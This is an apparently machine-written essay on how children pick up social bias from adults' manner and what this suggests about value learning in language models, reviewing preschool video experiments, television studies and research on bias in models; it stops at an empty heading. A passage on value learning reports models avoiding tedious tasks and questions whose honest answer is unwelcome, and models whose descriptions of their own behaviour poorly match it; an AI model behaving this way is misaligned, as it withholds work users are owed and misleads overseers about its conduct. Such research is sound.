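# What implicit acquisition of social bias in children suggests about value learning in AI

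## Background: bias, values and three meanings of implicit

Social bias is a preference for or against a person because of the group they belong to, or a preference for one group over another. Children show it before they start school, and psychologists have long suspected that children learn much of it from how adults behave, with little or no instruction. AI researchers face a related question about value learning, the process by which an AI system comes to represent what people value, or to act on values of its own. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text, examples and ratings, and can end up with preferences that aren't stated anywhere in that material.

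### Parents' silence and children's bias

Parents who say nothing prejudiced can have prejudiced children. Castelli, Zogmaister and Tomelleri (2009), in *The Transmission of Racial Attitudes Within the Family*, measured the racial attitudes of White parents and their three- to six-year-olds, and found no relation between the parents' stated attitudes and the children's responses. The mothers' scores on an indirect test, which never asks about the attitude, did predict the children's attitudes, but the fathers' scores did not. The American psychologist Gordon Allport had suggested in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) that a child whose parents never teach prejudice may still catch it from "an infected atmosphere", but he did not say how this happens.

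Some White parents do not think race is worth discussing with their children, and others think it is important but avoid the subject. *What Do White Parents Teach Youth About Race?* classifies that avoidance as a form of racial socialisation.

Parents' and children's attitudes towards social groups usually do go together to some degree. *The apple does not fall far from the tree, or does It?* (2013) pooled 131 studies of more than 45,000 parent–child pairs and found a medium-sized average correlation. This doesn't show whether parents shaped their children or both absorbed the attitudes of the same neighbourhood. Simons, Jaspers and van Tubergen (2025), in *Socialisation and ethnic majorities' attitudes towards ethnic minorities*, pooled 75 later studies and found that people's attitudes correlate more strongly with the norms of their peers than with those of their parents or teachers. Attitudes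 also correlate more strongly with the norms people perceive around them than with the norms others actually hold. This fits the idea that people absorb attitudes from a general atmosphere, though they may also project their own attitudes onto their surroundings.

### How developers build a language model

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. The parameters start out random, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and developers adjust them in stages. Unstated values could enter at nearly every stage.

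In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), training raises the sum of log P(x_t | x_<t) over every position t, where x_t is the actual next token and x_<t is everything before it. This objective does not separate facts from attitudes. If writers use warmer words for one group than for another, a model that predicts their text well has to learn the difference, even if no writer states a preference. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions.

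Developers then fine-tune the base model on a smaller, chosen set of instructions paired with good responses. These responses can teach the model beliefs that they rarely state. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They wrote each training set from a single belief about oneself, such as being incapable or unlovable, and at most 1.2% of the replies contained words naming a belief. On a questionnaire written by clinicians, the trained models chose answers that fitted the belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, on kinds of question that the training had not covered. The study tested beliefs about the self, but fine-tuning could instil beliefs about social groups in the same way.

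In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt, people rank or compare them, and a separate reward model learns to predict which response people prefer. Training then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Raters need not explain their choices, so the language model could pick up a taste that many of them share without anyone having written it down. Developers can also use another language model as the judge, which is easier to scale but, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), may introduce the judge's own biases.

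Much current reinforcement learning uses no ratings. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent tasks and reward outcomes that a program can check. This reduces the influence of raters' tastes. But the method only reshapes attempts that the model already makes, so leanings from earlier training stages may well survive.

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student can acquire the teacher's habits as well as its skills. In experiments on subliminal learning, the student acquires a trait from data with no apparent connection to it.

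### Implicit cues, implicit learning and implicit measures

The word "implicit" can describe the evidence a learner receives, the way the learner learns, or the way a researcher tests what was learned. Learning can be implicit in one of these senses without being implicit in the others.

An implicit cue carries information without stating it. A child sees one when an adult greets two people in the same words but smiles at one and scowls at the other, as in the video experiments with preschoolers. For a language model, the cue has to be in the text. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested models on passages about people whose social group was either named or only hinted at through typical characteristics. Some passages were ambiguous, so the right response was to decline to guess. On these, average accuracy among open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) fell from 0.87 when the group was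 named to 0.27 when it was hinted at, and the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.31. When the passage contained the answer, hints produced almost no bias. The parallel with the child is loose, because the models received these cues after training, while the child sees the cue during learning.

Implicit learning is learning that the learner does not intend and cannot report. Weisbuch and Pauker (2011), in *The Nonverbal Transmission of Intergroup Bias*, add that what is learned is a regular but complex pattern and that people do not know how they learned it. For example, young children speak fluently but cannot describe the rules of grammar they follow. In laboratory studies, children look at strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. *How Explicit and Implicit Test Instructions in an Implicit Learning Task* describes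 one such study, in which six-year-olds did as well as fifteen-year-olds and both groups scored above chance.

Something close to this happens in models. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) invented 100 characters with hidden preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about noise or price in a washing machine. They fine-tuned a model on the characters' choices without ever stating the preferences, then asked it in separate conversations to put numbers on them. Early in training, the preferences implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden ones, but the preferences it reported correlated at only about 0.25 with those implied by its choices. The correlation between its reports and its choices later reached 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. For a while, then, the model followed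 preferences it could not describe accurately. The requirement that the learner not intend to learn has no obvious counterpart in a model.

An implicit measure assesses people's attitudes without asking about them directly. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words or pictures with two keys. If someone sorts faster when one group shares a key with pleasant words than when it shares a key with unpleasant ones, researchers infer a stronger association between that group and pleasantness. Results on implicit measures can differ from what people say when asked, even in young children. In *Racial Categorization Predicts Implicit Racial Bias in Preschool Children*, children's racial bias on an implicit measure was uncorrelated with the bias they expressed when asked.

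Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, built a version for models. The prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" and tells the model to write one of two names, say Julia or Ben, after each. The score is the share of wedding words given to Julia plus the share of office words given to Ben, minus 1. A model that gives all seven wedding words to Julia and all seven office words to Ben scores 1. One that gives Julia three of the wedding words and Ben six of the office words scores 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, had looked almost unbiased on direct tests, where it correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of ambiguous questions. On the word-pairing test, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found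 bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

### How the meanings get confused

Children may learn bias from implicit cues, such as tone and posture, but this does not mean that they learn it without awareness. Nor does it mean that the bias will show only on an implicit measure and stay hidden when an adult asks. Most of the preschoolers in the video experiments could say which woman the adult liked better, and when an experimenter asked for their own favourite, they tended to point to the same woman.

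It is equally unsafe to infer an unconscious attitude from an implicit measure. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021), whose lead author helped invent the test, recommends using "implicit" to mean only that the measurement is indirect, because an indirect measure is not a pure indicator of an unconscious process. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* points out that people can predict their own IAT results quite accurately. That would be odd if the test measured attitudes hidden from them. Sherman and Klein (2021), in *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research*, trace several of the field's errors to unexamined assumptions about how measures, attitudes and mental processes relate. Public accounts still equate "implicit" with "unconscious". ASU News' *ASU study* (2023), which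 reported that parents' racial attitudes predicted their children's generosity, defined implicit racial biases as preferences "outside of a person's awareness".

People who write about AI have picked up the same habit. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the IAT as a test of "subconscious associations" and says that models "analogously" learn implicit associations from text. But pretraining data contain both openly stated stereotypes and hints, and a high score on a word-pairing test does not show which the model learned from. To find out, researchers have to control the training data, as Atkinson and colleagues and Wu and colleagues did.

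### Knowing a value and adopting it

Value learning has two easily confused senses. In the first, a system works out what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats ratings as partial observations of an underlying utility function, a rule that scores how desirable each behaviour is. In the second, the system develops preferences that guide its own choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models avoided tedious work and questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. The models' training objectives did not explain many of the preferences, and the preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models.

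This is the difference between knowing a value, which is being able to predict what others favour, and adopting it, which is favouring it oneself. Weisbuch and Pauker make the same distinction in people. They argue that someone who watches others recoil from a group learns to expect that reaction, but that this alone does not explain why the observer comes to dislike the group too. They propose two explanations. The observer may take the reaction as evidence that the group is dangerous or unpleasant, which should matter only to people who are unsure about the group. Or the observer may want to fit in, which should lead people to copy mostly members of their own group. Neither explanation has an obvious equivalent in next-token prediction.

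A model can use a character's preference without sharing it, as when it picks a quiet washing machine for Gregor Samsa. But in models the two don't seem to be fully separate. Wu and colleagues trained models on the same sentences, presented either as the model's own replies or as the thoughts of someone called Sam. In one model, the trained belief spread to new kinds of question by 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies and by 16.5 when they were Sam's thoughts. Training on Sam's thoughts changed judgements about Sam more than judgements about the model itself, but it changed both, as well as judgements about a third person who had never appeared in the data. The training also had effects beyond the questionnaire. On factual questions that the models could get right, those trained to react as though incapable replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often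 as those trained to react as though capable.

Asking a model which values it has adopted is a poor way to find out, and its choices are better evidence. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' descriptions of how they would behave with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations and found an average correlation of 0.04. A model's answers about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour better than its answers about itself.

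### What would make a finding about children relevant to models

A finding about children can inform us about models through a shared input, a shared mechanism or a shared outcome.

The input is shared when children and models get the same kind of evidence, such as which words people habitually use together. A model trained on text has no access to a scowl or a cold tone of voice, only to what people write about them, so experiments that depend on such signals transfer badly to models in this respect.

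A shared mechanism would be more useful, because whatever disrupts the learning or its expression in children should then do the same in models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a prediction of this sort, drawn from research on human cognition. People's scores on implicit measures may reflect statistical learning, in which they pick up regularities from how often things occur or occur together. Deliberate reasoning harms people's performance on tasks that depend on such learning, and earlier work had found the same in models. So a model that reasons step by step before it answers should show weaker associations. On the word-pairing test, reasoning reduced average bias from 0.59 to 0.18 in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Average bias was 0.41 in an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning and 0.13 in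 one with it, while Google's and Meta's models barely changed. Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often appears near "damage" and "illness". Reasoning did not produce a corresponding reduction in these associations, as it should have if it weakened learned associations in general. Developers' training against open prejudice may account for some of the difference.

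A shared outcome, meaning only that children and models end up with the same bias, is the weakest of the three grounds. Bai and colleagues found stereotypes in models that mirror those in society, but expressly declined to draw on psychology to speculate about their mechanisms. A preschooler may avoid a group to fit in with the family, while a model may reproduce the word pairings of its training text. Even if their scores matched exactly, there would be no reason to expect that what changes the child's mind would also change the model's answers.

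## Experiments in which children watch adults favour one person over another

Parents and children tend to hold similar attitudes, but that similarity cannot show that children pick up a bias by watching adults. An experiment can test whether they do, because the researcher decides what the child sees. In the usual design, children watch an adult treat a stranger warmly or coldly and then answer questions about the stranger. In some of these experiments the children came to share the adult's preference, while in others they recognised it but did not share it.

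### The 2017 video experiments

The best-known experiments are reported in *"Catching" Social Bias* (Skinner, Meltzoff and Olson, 2017). Four- and five-year-olds watched a video, about 30 seconds long, of two women, one in a black shirt and one in dark red. An actor appeared between the women and said "hi" to each. A second actor then greeted them in the same way and gave each a coloured toy egg. Both actors smiled at one woman, leaned towards her and spoke warmly. They scowled at the other, leaned away and spoke coldly, and the second actor was obviously reluctant to give her the egg. The actors said the same words to both women, and both women reacted in the same nearly neutral way, so only the actors' manner marked one as less likeable. The researchers varied which woman the actors favoured, so a general liking for one face or shirt could not explain the results.

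Each child watched the video twice and then made four choices. The child pointed to the woman they liked better, and then to the one who should get a stuffed toy. In another video, one woman called an unfamiliar wooden block a "snegg" and the other called it a "hoon", and the child had to say what it was. Finally, one woman put a small purple cone on her head, the other pretended to drink from it, and the child showed the experimenter what to do with it. The last two tasks measure bias indirectly, because children more readily copy people they like than people they don't.

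In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether the preference would spread to the women's friends. The experimenter now told the children that one woman was "in the dark-red group" and the other "in the black group". After the first three choices, the experimenter introduced each woman's best friend, who was from the same colour group. The children said which friend they liked better, and the friends demonstrated what to do with the cone.

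| Share of children choosing the favoured woman or her friend (chance is 50%) | Experiment 1 (67 children) | Experiment 2 (81 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the favoured woman better | 67% | 75% |
| Gave her the toy | 66% | 69% |
| Used her word for the block | 63% | 62% |
| Copied her action | 57% (not significant) | not tested |
| Liked her friend better | not tested | 56% (not significant) |
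| Copied her friend's action | not tested | 62% |

In Experiment 1, children chose the favoured woman an average of 2.52 times out of four, compared with two expected from guessing. This is a medium effect by convention (d = 0.52), but a third of the children preferred the woman both actors had scowled at. The children also said whether they liked their chosen woman "a little bit better" or "a lot better". When the researchers took these answers into account, the effect on liking was 0.30 in the first experiment and 0.47 in the second.

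The bias spread more weakly to the favoured woman's friend. Children chose her an average of 1.17 times out of two, compared with one expected from guessing (effect size 0.25), and most of that effect came from the copying task. The researchers considered whether this bias might show only on indirect measures, but they thought random noise could explain the pattern equally well. The design also can't show whether the bias spread through friendship or group membership, because the friend also belonged to the favoured woman's group. A child who thinks that nice people have nice friends would give the same answers as one who thinks that everyone in dark red is nice.

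### How obvious the signals were

Some children did not notice the actors' preference. At the end of each session, the experimenter asked which woman the actor liked better. Ten of the 81 children recruited for the first experiment and 17 of the 107 recruited for the second answered wrongly. Skinner and colleagues left these children out of the main analysis, along with 13 who gave incomplete data. Including the children who had answered wrongly weakened the effects slightly but did not reverse any of them. The researchers also recruited three-year-olds at first, but stopped because these children struggled with the tasks and had trouble picking up the signals.

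The researchers excluded children who gave the wrong answer because they considered the bias in the video fairly obvious and thought a child who missed it had probably not been watching. They say it is an open question whether subtle signals can spread bias. Because of the exclusions, the main results also cannot show whether children absorb a bias they haven't noticed.

Later descriptions of this work are less careful. Meltzoff's 2021 slides for a US National Academies workshop, *Acquiring Social Bias in Early Childhood*, presented the experiments under the heading "Ubiquitous Implicit Learning". The cues were implicit, but the 2017 experiments did not show that the learning was implicit too. *Young Children & Implicit Racial Biases*, an essay Meltzoff co-wrote, goes further and states that before kindergarten "racial biases are caught even when not explicitly taught", although the 2017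 experiments used shirt colours rather than race.

Children can draw conclusions from subtler signals than a scowl. In a conference paper on hesitation and surprise, Morris and Shaw told 120 children aged four to nine about a boy who asks an adult for a toy. The adult always agreed, but sometimes said "Oh really? Um…" first. The children then guessed which toy the boy had asked for. Six- and seven-year-olds guessed a toy that boys are not supposed to want 12% of the time when the adult agreed smoothly and 38% of the time when the adult hesitated. In a second experiment, also with 120 children, an adult from an alien species praised three young aliens' hats but hesitated over one of them. The older children judged that hat to be a weirder choice. Children of all ages guessed that it belonged to an alien who was teased by others.

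These children worked out what the adult expected or thought normal. Morris and Shaw did not report whether the children themselves came to dislike the hat or its wearer. *When Success Is Surprising* examines what children infer about people's competence from someone's surprise. It raises the possibility that an adult who looks surprised when a girl does well at maths may convey a stereotype without showing any dislike, but leaves this to future work.

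### From one person to a whole group

The 2017 friend test was weak evidence about prejudice against groups. In *Acquiring group bias* (2020), Skinner, Olson and Meltzoff therefore ran two more experiments, both preregistered, to test how far the preference would spread. Four- and five-year-olds watched one adult speak warmly to a person from "Redvale" and with cold contempt to a person from "Blackpine", or the other way round. Both places were invented. The children then answered questions about the two people and the places they came from. They favoured the person who had been treated more warmly, as in the main 2017 result, and they also favoured that person's group, whether it was small or large.

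The other two measures, imitation and willingness to interact, are harder to judge. University of Georgia's *Nonverbal signals can create bias against larger groups* quotes Skinner as saying that the children were more likely to imitate the favoured person's words and actions, and that they preferred to interact with members of that person's group. In an interview about the research, also titled *Acquiring Group Bias*, Skinner more cautiously described "a tendency" to favour that group's word for an unfamiliar object and to show more interest in meeting its members. As in 2017, the children compared a warmly treated person with a coldly treated one, so the results show which of the two groups they preferred but do not show that they came to dislike either.

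Castelli, De Dea and Nesdale (2008) had already studied a real social group by showing White Italian children aged three to six a video of a White adult talking with a Black adult. The White adult's words were either friendly or neutral and, independently, their manner was either relaxed or uneasy and distant, with little eye contact. The children's attitudes to the Black adult depended on the White adult's manner, and they "seemingly ignored the verbal messages", according to Scientific American's *How Kids Catch Our Social Biases*. In a second experiment, children who had seen the uneasy version were also less positive about another Black adult who had not been in the video.

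White Italian children of this age typically already prefer White people, so the video may have strengthened a bias these children had before they watched it. The 2017 experiment used strangers in coloured shirts to avoid this problem. That gave it more control, but a child has much less reason to care about shirt colour than about race.

In 2021, psychologists at the University of York tested whether children also learn from the reactions of other children. They showed 120 five- to seven-year-olds pairs of photographs of children's faces that adults had rated as similarly trustworthy. Other children's faces, shown in profile, appeared to look at each photograph and became either happy or afraid. When asked which of the pair was nicer, the children chose the face that had received happy looks an average of 5.25 times out of eight, where guessing would give four. The effect was larger in seven-year-olds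 (d = 1.02) than in five-year-olds (d = 0.45).

The York team then blended the four boys' faces that had drawn smiles into one face, did the same with the girls' faces, and made matching blends of the faces that had drawn fear. When asked to choose between the blends, children did no better than chance. In a second study, with 40 children, each test face was 70% one of the original faces and 30% a new one, and the preference reappeared (d = 0.59). So children extended the preference to someone who looked very like the original person, which is a much narrower generalisation than extending it to a nationality after seeing one member.

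None of these experiments shows how long children keep a preference they pick up from an adult's manner. The children in the 2017 study answered within minutes of watching the video. Meltzoff listed this as an open question, along with whether children would learn more from their own parents than from strangers. Skinner argued in University of Washington's *Children can catch social bias through non verbal signals expressed by adults* (2016) that a laboratory video probably understates the effect, because in daily life children are likely to see several people behave coldly towards many members of a group. That may be so, but children probably also see more warmth than coldness, as the 2017 paper acknowledges, and some of that warmth may be directed at the same group.

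### Children who saw the bias and did not share it

Psychologists at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków published an experiment in 2019 that had a different result from the 2017 experiments. They analysed data from 175 children aged five to seven at six nursery schools, a larger sample than in either 2017 experiment. Each child watched a 26-second video of a man from a red sports team talking to a man from a yellow one. In the warm version, the red player shook hands firmly, stood close, kept eye contact and spoke pleasantly. In the cold version, he gave a limp handshake, stood sideways at a distance with his arms folded, looked away and spoke unpleasantly. Both versions used the same neutral words, though these drew attention to the teams. The researchers put red T-shirts on some of the children and yellow ones on others, and left the rest without a team. The teams were minimal groups,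 which exist only by arbitrary label.

The children understood what they had seen. On a scale from 1 to 4, those who watched the warm version rated the red player's attitude to the yellow player at 3.43, and those who watched the cold version rated it at 2.83. They guessed that the red player would want to give the yellow player 6.24 of 15 sweets after the warm version and 5.46 after the cold one. Children who watched the cold version also expected him to feel less positive about another member of the yellow team, who had not appeared in the video.

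But the children's own attitudes to the yellow player (p = .401) and his teammate (p = .669) did not depend on which version they had seen. Instead, they rated the red player, who had been cold in one version, lower after that version (2.98) than after the warm one (3.33).

With roughly 87 children watching each version, the study had about a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (d = 0.5), but only about a 25% chance of detecting a small one (d = 0.2). The null result therefore counts against a medium-sized effect in this setting but leaves room for a small one. In an exploratory analysis, girls rated the yellow player lower after the cold version (2.94 against 3.29), while boys did not. This sex difference needs to be replicated before other work relies on it, because the statistical evidence for it was weak (p = .046), the men in the study were all strangers of the opposite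 sex to the girls, and no such difference had appeared in the Italian experiments.

The T-shirts were a way to test one explanation for why people adopt the attitudes they observe. If observers want to fit in, as Weisbuch and Pauker suggested, children on the red team should have copied the red player more than the other children did. They did not copy the red player significantly more (p = .138 for the combined effect of team and manner). Children on the red team rated the yellow player lower than children without a team did, whether the red player had been warm or cold. The test may have been too mild, since the teams meant little to the children, who showed no preference for their own team's colour when offered a red or yellow sticker at the end.

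In a US study, *Children's and Adults' Detection of Social Biases*, Lu, Lane and colleagues showed 79 children aged four to ten and 36 adults scenes in which a character repeatedly treated one invented group kindly and another badly. In one scene, a restaurant server takes orders from the "Zarpies" and ignores the "Flurps". After each unkind act, the researchers asked why the character had done it. They counted answers such as "She doesn't like Flurp people" as detections of bias. All the adults gave such an answer at least once, as did 90% of the children aged seven and over and 41% of those under seven. Of the participants who ever mentioned bias, 57% did so after a single unkind act.

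*By age 7, most children quickly spotted social biases* (Somers, 2026) reports that participants were as willing to befriend a member of the mistreated group at the end as at the beginning. In every age group, however, they had become less willing to befriend the character Ann. The researchers were surprised that willingness to befriend group members had not changed, because earlier evidence suggested that even young children form negative impressions of groups they see others mistreat. The Kraków result makes this finding look less like an exception.

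### Why the results differ

No single feature separates the experiments in which children took on the adult's preference from those in which they did not.

| Experiment | Target | What each child watched | Did the child's attitude follow the adult's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelli, De Dea and Nesdale (2008) | a Black adult | one target, treated warmly or coldly | yes |
| Skinner and colleagues (2017) | women in coloured shirts | two targets, one treated warmly and one coldly | yes |
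| Kraków (2019) | a player in a yellow shirt | one target, treated warmly or coldly | no |
| *Acquiring group bias* (2020) | people from invented places | two targets, one treated warmly and one coldly | yes |
| Lu and colleagues | invented groups | two groups, one treated kindly and one badly | no |

The way researchers ask the question probably matters a great deal, because a slight preference can show up in a forced choice but not in a rating. In the 2017 study, the children had to choose between two women. A child who likes both must still point to one, and the actors' smiles may be enough to decide which. The child may also take the question as a test of what the video showed and answer accordingly. In the Kraków study, each child rated one man on a scale, and most of the ratings were friendly. The researchers there suggest that children learn a rule about being nice to people and need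 more than a 26-second video to break it.

Seeing an adult treat two people differently could also affect whom the child blames. An adult who is warm to one woman and cold to another can clearly be pleasant, so the child may attribute the coldness to something about the woman who receives it. A man who is cold to the only person he meets may just be unfriendly, which would explain why the Kraków children turned against him. This reasoning does not explain why people turned against Ann, who was kind to half the people she met. However, Ann's behaviour was ruder than a cold tone of voice, and the researchers kept asking why she behaved as she did, which may have kept attention on her motives.

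Observers often blame the target for how others treat them. In research with adults that University of Georgia also describes, Skinner found that people formed attitudes to a man from the way others treated him, but attributed those attitudes to the man's own behaviour, even when he had responded neutrally. *Transmission of social bias through observational learning* reports the same mistake in a learning game. Participants watched a demonstrator who preferred to interact with members of one of two equally generous groups. They then showed a similar preference, which they attributed more to how the players had behaved than to the demonstrator's bias. A computer model of their choices suggested that they had treated the demonstrator's actions as rewarding in themselves, as well as learning from how generous the players were. If children make the same mistake, they should acquire a bias when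 they blame the target and resist it when they blame the adult. Nobody has yet tested this by steering children towards one explanation or the other.

The Kraków procedure may have accidentally steered the children. The researchers first asked how the two men felt about each other and only later how the child felt about them. A child who has just said that the red player dislikes the yellow one has had a chance to separate the player's opinion from their own. In the 2017 study, the question about the actor's preference came last.

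The signals were also weaker in Kraków. Even after the cold version, children rated the red player's attitude as slightly positive. The children in 2017 saw two adults agree, watched the video twice, and stayed in the analysis only if they had understood the message. A second adult isn't essential, since the Redvale and Blackpine video had only one, but the exclusions and the repetition could well have made the 2017 effect larger. The Kraków researchers suggest the difference between shirt colours and race as an explanation. That fits the Italian result but not the 2017 and 2020 results, where the groups were just as artificial. The most informative next experiment would use one set of videos, ask some children to choose and others to rate, and vary whether each child sees one target or two.

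The Kraków and Vanderbilt children show that a child can know a value without adopting it. They could predict whom the adult would favour, and in Kraków even how many sweets he would give, without favouring that person themselves. Knowing and adopting a value were less separate in the language models that Wu and colleagues trained on Sam's thoughts. The comparison is rough, since a child in Kraków saw only one short video. But it suggests that a child can resist a biased adult's influence by disliking the adult, and training by prediction has no clear counterpart to this.

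### Spoken messages

Open insults also influence children's attitudes, and the evidence for this comes from stricter measures. In *The Influence of Direct and Overheard Messages on Children's Attitudes*, Lane, Conder and Rottman had an adult tell children that an invented people, called Gearoos or Flurps, were "really bad people" who ate disgusting food, wore weird clothes and had an ugly-sounding language. The message took about nine seconds. Some children heard it face to face during a picture-finding game, and others overheard the adult say it on the phone. A different adult then asked about the group, so the children had less reason to give answers that would please the first. The researchers asked about one group at a time rather than making children choose between groups, because children seldom face that choice in real life.

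The first study, with 54 children, gave weak results. Children had to judge the insulted group and a second unfamiliar one, and they became confused if the second group came first. The analysis therefore covered only the 29 children asked about the insulted group first. Of these, 41% wanted to be friends with a member of the insulted group, and 41% with a member of the other group. Overhearing the message had little effect, while hearing it directly affected mainly older children.

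The second study had 99 children aged four to nine, who judged only one group. Of those who had heard nothing about the group, 67% said they would be friends with a member, compared with 39% of those who overheard the insults and 21% of those who heard them directly. Children also rated how good the group was on a scale from 0 to 1, and their ratings were 0.22 lower if they had overheard the message and 0.39 lower if they had heard it directly. Both effects held across the whole age range. On other measures, the message affected only older children. For example, it made eight-year-olds draw themselves further away from a member of the group. The message had no effect on how wrong the children thought it was to tease a member or steal their food.

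In *Overhearing Brief Negative Messages has Lasting Effects on Children's Attitudes*, Conder and Lane had children overhear a stranger. While 121 children aged four to nine searched for people hidden in a picture, a nearby laptop received what seemed to be a video call. For half of the children, the caller insulted the Gearoos or Flurps for about ten seconds. The other half overheard the same call without the insults. The caller was a woman for some children and a seven-year-old girl for others. About two weeks later, another experimenter asked all the questions again.

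The youngest children, aged four and five, were generally unaffected. From the age of six, children who had overheard the insults rated the group as less good than children who had not, and from seven they were less willing to be friends with a member. By eight, they were also less willing to try the group's games, food and clothes. These differences remained two weeks later. The insults affected how far away children drew themselves only at the second session. Insults from a girl had as much effect as insults from a woman. The insults did not change how many of ten stickers children gave to a member of the group at either session. Conder and Lane suspect this was a poor test, because children could keep any stickers they didn't give away and so had a reason to give few, whatever they thought of the group.

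Four- and five-year-olds followed the actors' manner in the 2017 study and ignored the caller's insults, but the two tests differed too much to show that preschoolers learn from tone of voice before they learn from words. In 2017, the children saw the targets in a video, which they watched twice with nothing else to do. The caller talked about people the children never saw, while the children were busy with a game. When the speaker was familiar and in the room, as in the second study by Lane and colleagues, even four- and five-year-olds became less willing to befriend the group's members. Conder and Lane suggest that younger children may also treat an insult as information about a group without yet letting it affect how they feel. In their data, children's ratings of how good the group was changed at an age one year younger than their wish to be friends did.

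Spoken insults give a child more information than a scowl does. A child who hears that a group is bad and eats disgusting food is given reasons to dislike the whole group. A child who sees an adult scowl at one woman has to guess the reason and whether it applies to anyone else. Insults are also closer than scowls to what a language model learns from, so the more relevant evidence for models is that a few overheard sentences about strangers can change an eight-year-old's attitudes for at least two weeks.

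Words may help to undo a bias as well as create one. In her interview on *Acquiring Group Bias*, Skinner suggests that giving children some positive information about the targets of cold treatment "might go a long way". The Italian experiments offer little encouragement, since friendly words made no difference when the speaker's manner was cold. But those words were addressed to the Black adult and told the child nothing about him. In an earlier experiment that Conder and Lane describe, positive claims about a Black character reduced the pro-White bias of White and Asian children aged eight to twelve. They had no effect on younger children, the age group in which a cold manner could create a preference in the 2017 and 2020 experiments.

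## Television, parents and teachers: bias outside the laboratory

The actors in the preschool videos smiled and scowled on instruction, and the children had little else to watch. In ordinary life, people show favour more subtly, while doing other things, and rarely mean to teach anyone. Researchers have looked for such signals on television, in families and in classrooms. The television studies are the most detailed, although the best-known ones tested adults.

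### Race bias on popular television

Weisbuch, Pauker and Ambady (2009), in *The Subtle Transmission of Race Bias via Televised Nonverbal Behavior*, examined whether characters on American television treat White people more warmly than Black people, and whether viewers absorb the difference. The viewers they studied were White US undergraduates, not children.

The researchers chose 11 popular shows, each with an average weekly audience of nine million, in which White and Black characters of similar status appeared regularly. They cut nine ten-second clips for each of 30 characters, using a fixed rule to select the moments so that they could not pick scenes that suited their hypothesis. They then removed the sound and cropped out the character. Twenty-three students who had never watched the shows rated how well the people still visible treated the unseen character, on a scale from −3 to +3.

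White characters received an average rating of 0.16 and Black characters −0.04 (p = .047). Both figures are close to neutral, and on two of the shows Black characters were rated slightly higher. Students who knew the shows saw no significant difference between the White and Black characters in attractiveness, sociability, kindness or intelligence, so these qualities probably don't explain the gap. Another group read transcripts of what the other characters said, and their ratings also favoured White characters. That gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.20 for manner, and was not statistically significant. With only 30 characters, the study cannot show that the bias lay in manner alone.

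Students who watched the more biased shows tended to have more pro-White scores on the IAT. The researchers gave each of 53 students an exposure score by averaging the bias of the shows the student watched. This score correlated with IAT results at r = 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of their variation. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly lie between almost zero and about 0.5. Even a firm correlation would not show that the shows caused the bias, because biased viewers may prefer biased shows.

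To test whether such scenes can change viewers, the researchers showed silent clips to other White students. In the pro-White set, people reacted warmly to White characters and coldly to Black ones, while in the pro-Black set they did the reverse. The students then took the IAT in what they believed was a separate study. Those who had seen the pro-White set showed more pro-White bias than those who had seen the pro-Black set. This happened in an experiment with 62 students (p = .05), where the same characters appeared in both sets, and in another with 35 (p = .04). Neither experiment had a neutral set, so the results cannot show whether the pro-White clips raised the bias or the pro-Black clips lowered it.

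A final experiment, with 56 students, added neutral clips. It replaced the IAT with a test of how quickly people respond to pleasant and unpleasant pictures after a face flashes up too briefly for them to notice. Both the pro-White and pro-Black clips made responses to faces from the favoured group more positive and left responses to faces from the other group unchanged. On a questionnaire about racial prejudice, students who had seen the pro-Black clips scored lower (1.83) than those who had seen neutral ones (2.26). The pro-White clips, which are closer to what television normally shows, made no difference (2.22). The researchers suspect that people are too wary of sounding prejudiced for such scores to rise.

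The viewers do not seem to have known what they were learning. The researchers told 22 more White students that the clips contained a hidden pattern, showed each of them one of the two sets from the smaller IAT experiment, and asked which race the characters had treated better. Half answered correctly, the rate expected from guessing. They could presumably see each smile and frown, but they missed the pattern across clips. This comes closer to implicit learning than the 2017 preschool experiments did, since the main analysis there left out children who had missed the adult's preference. But 22 people are too few to settle the matter. If 70% of viewers could spot the pattern, the test would have only about a 31% chance of detecting it. These students were also not the ones who took the IAT, so nobody checked whether the viewers with the most biased scores had noticed anything.

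### From one viewer to the next

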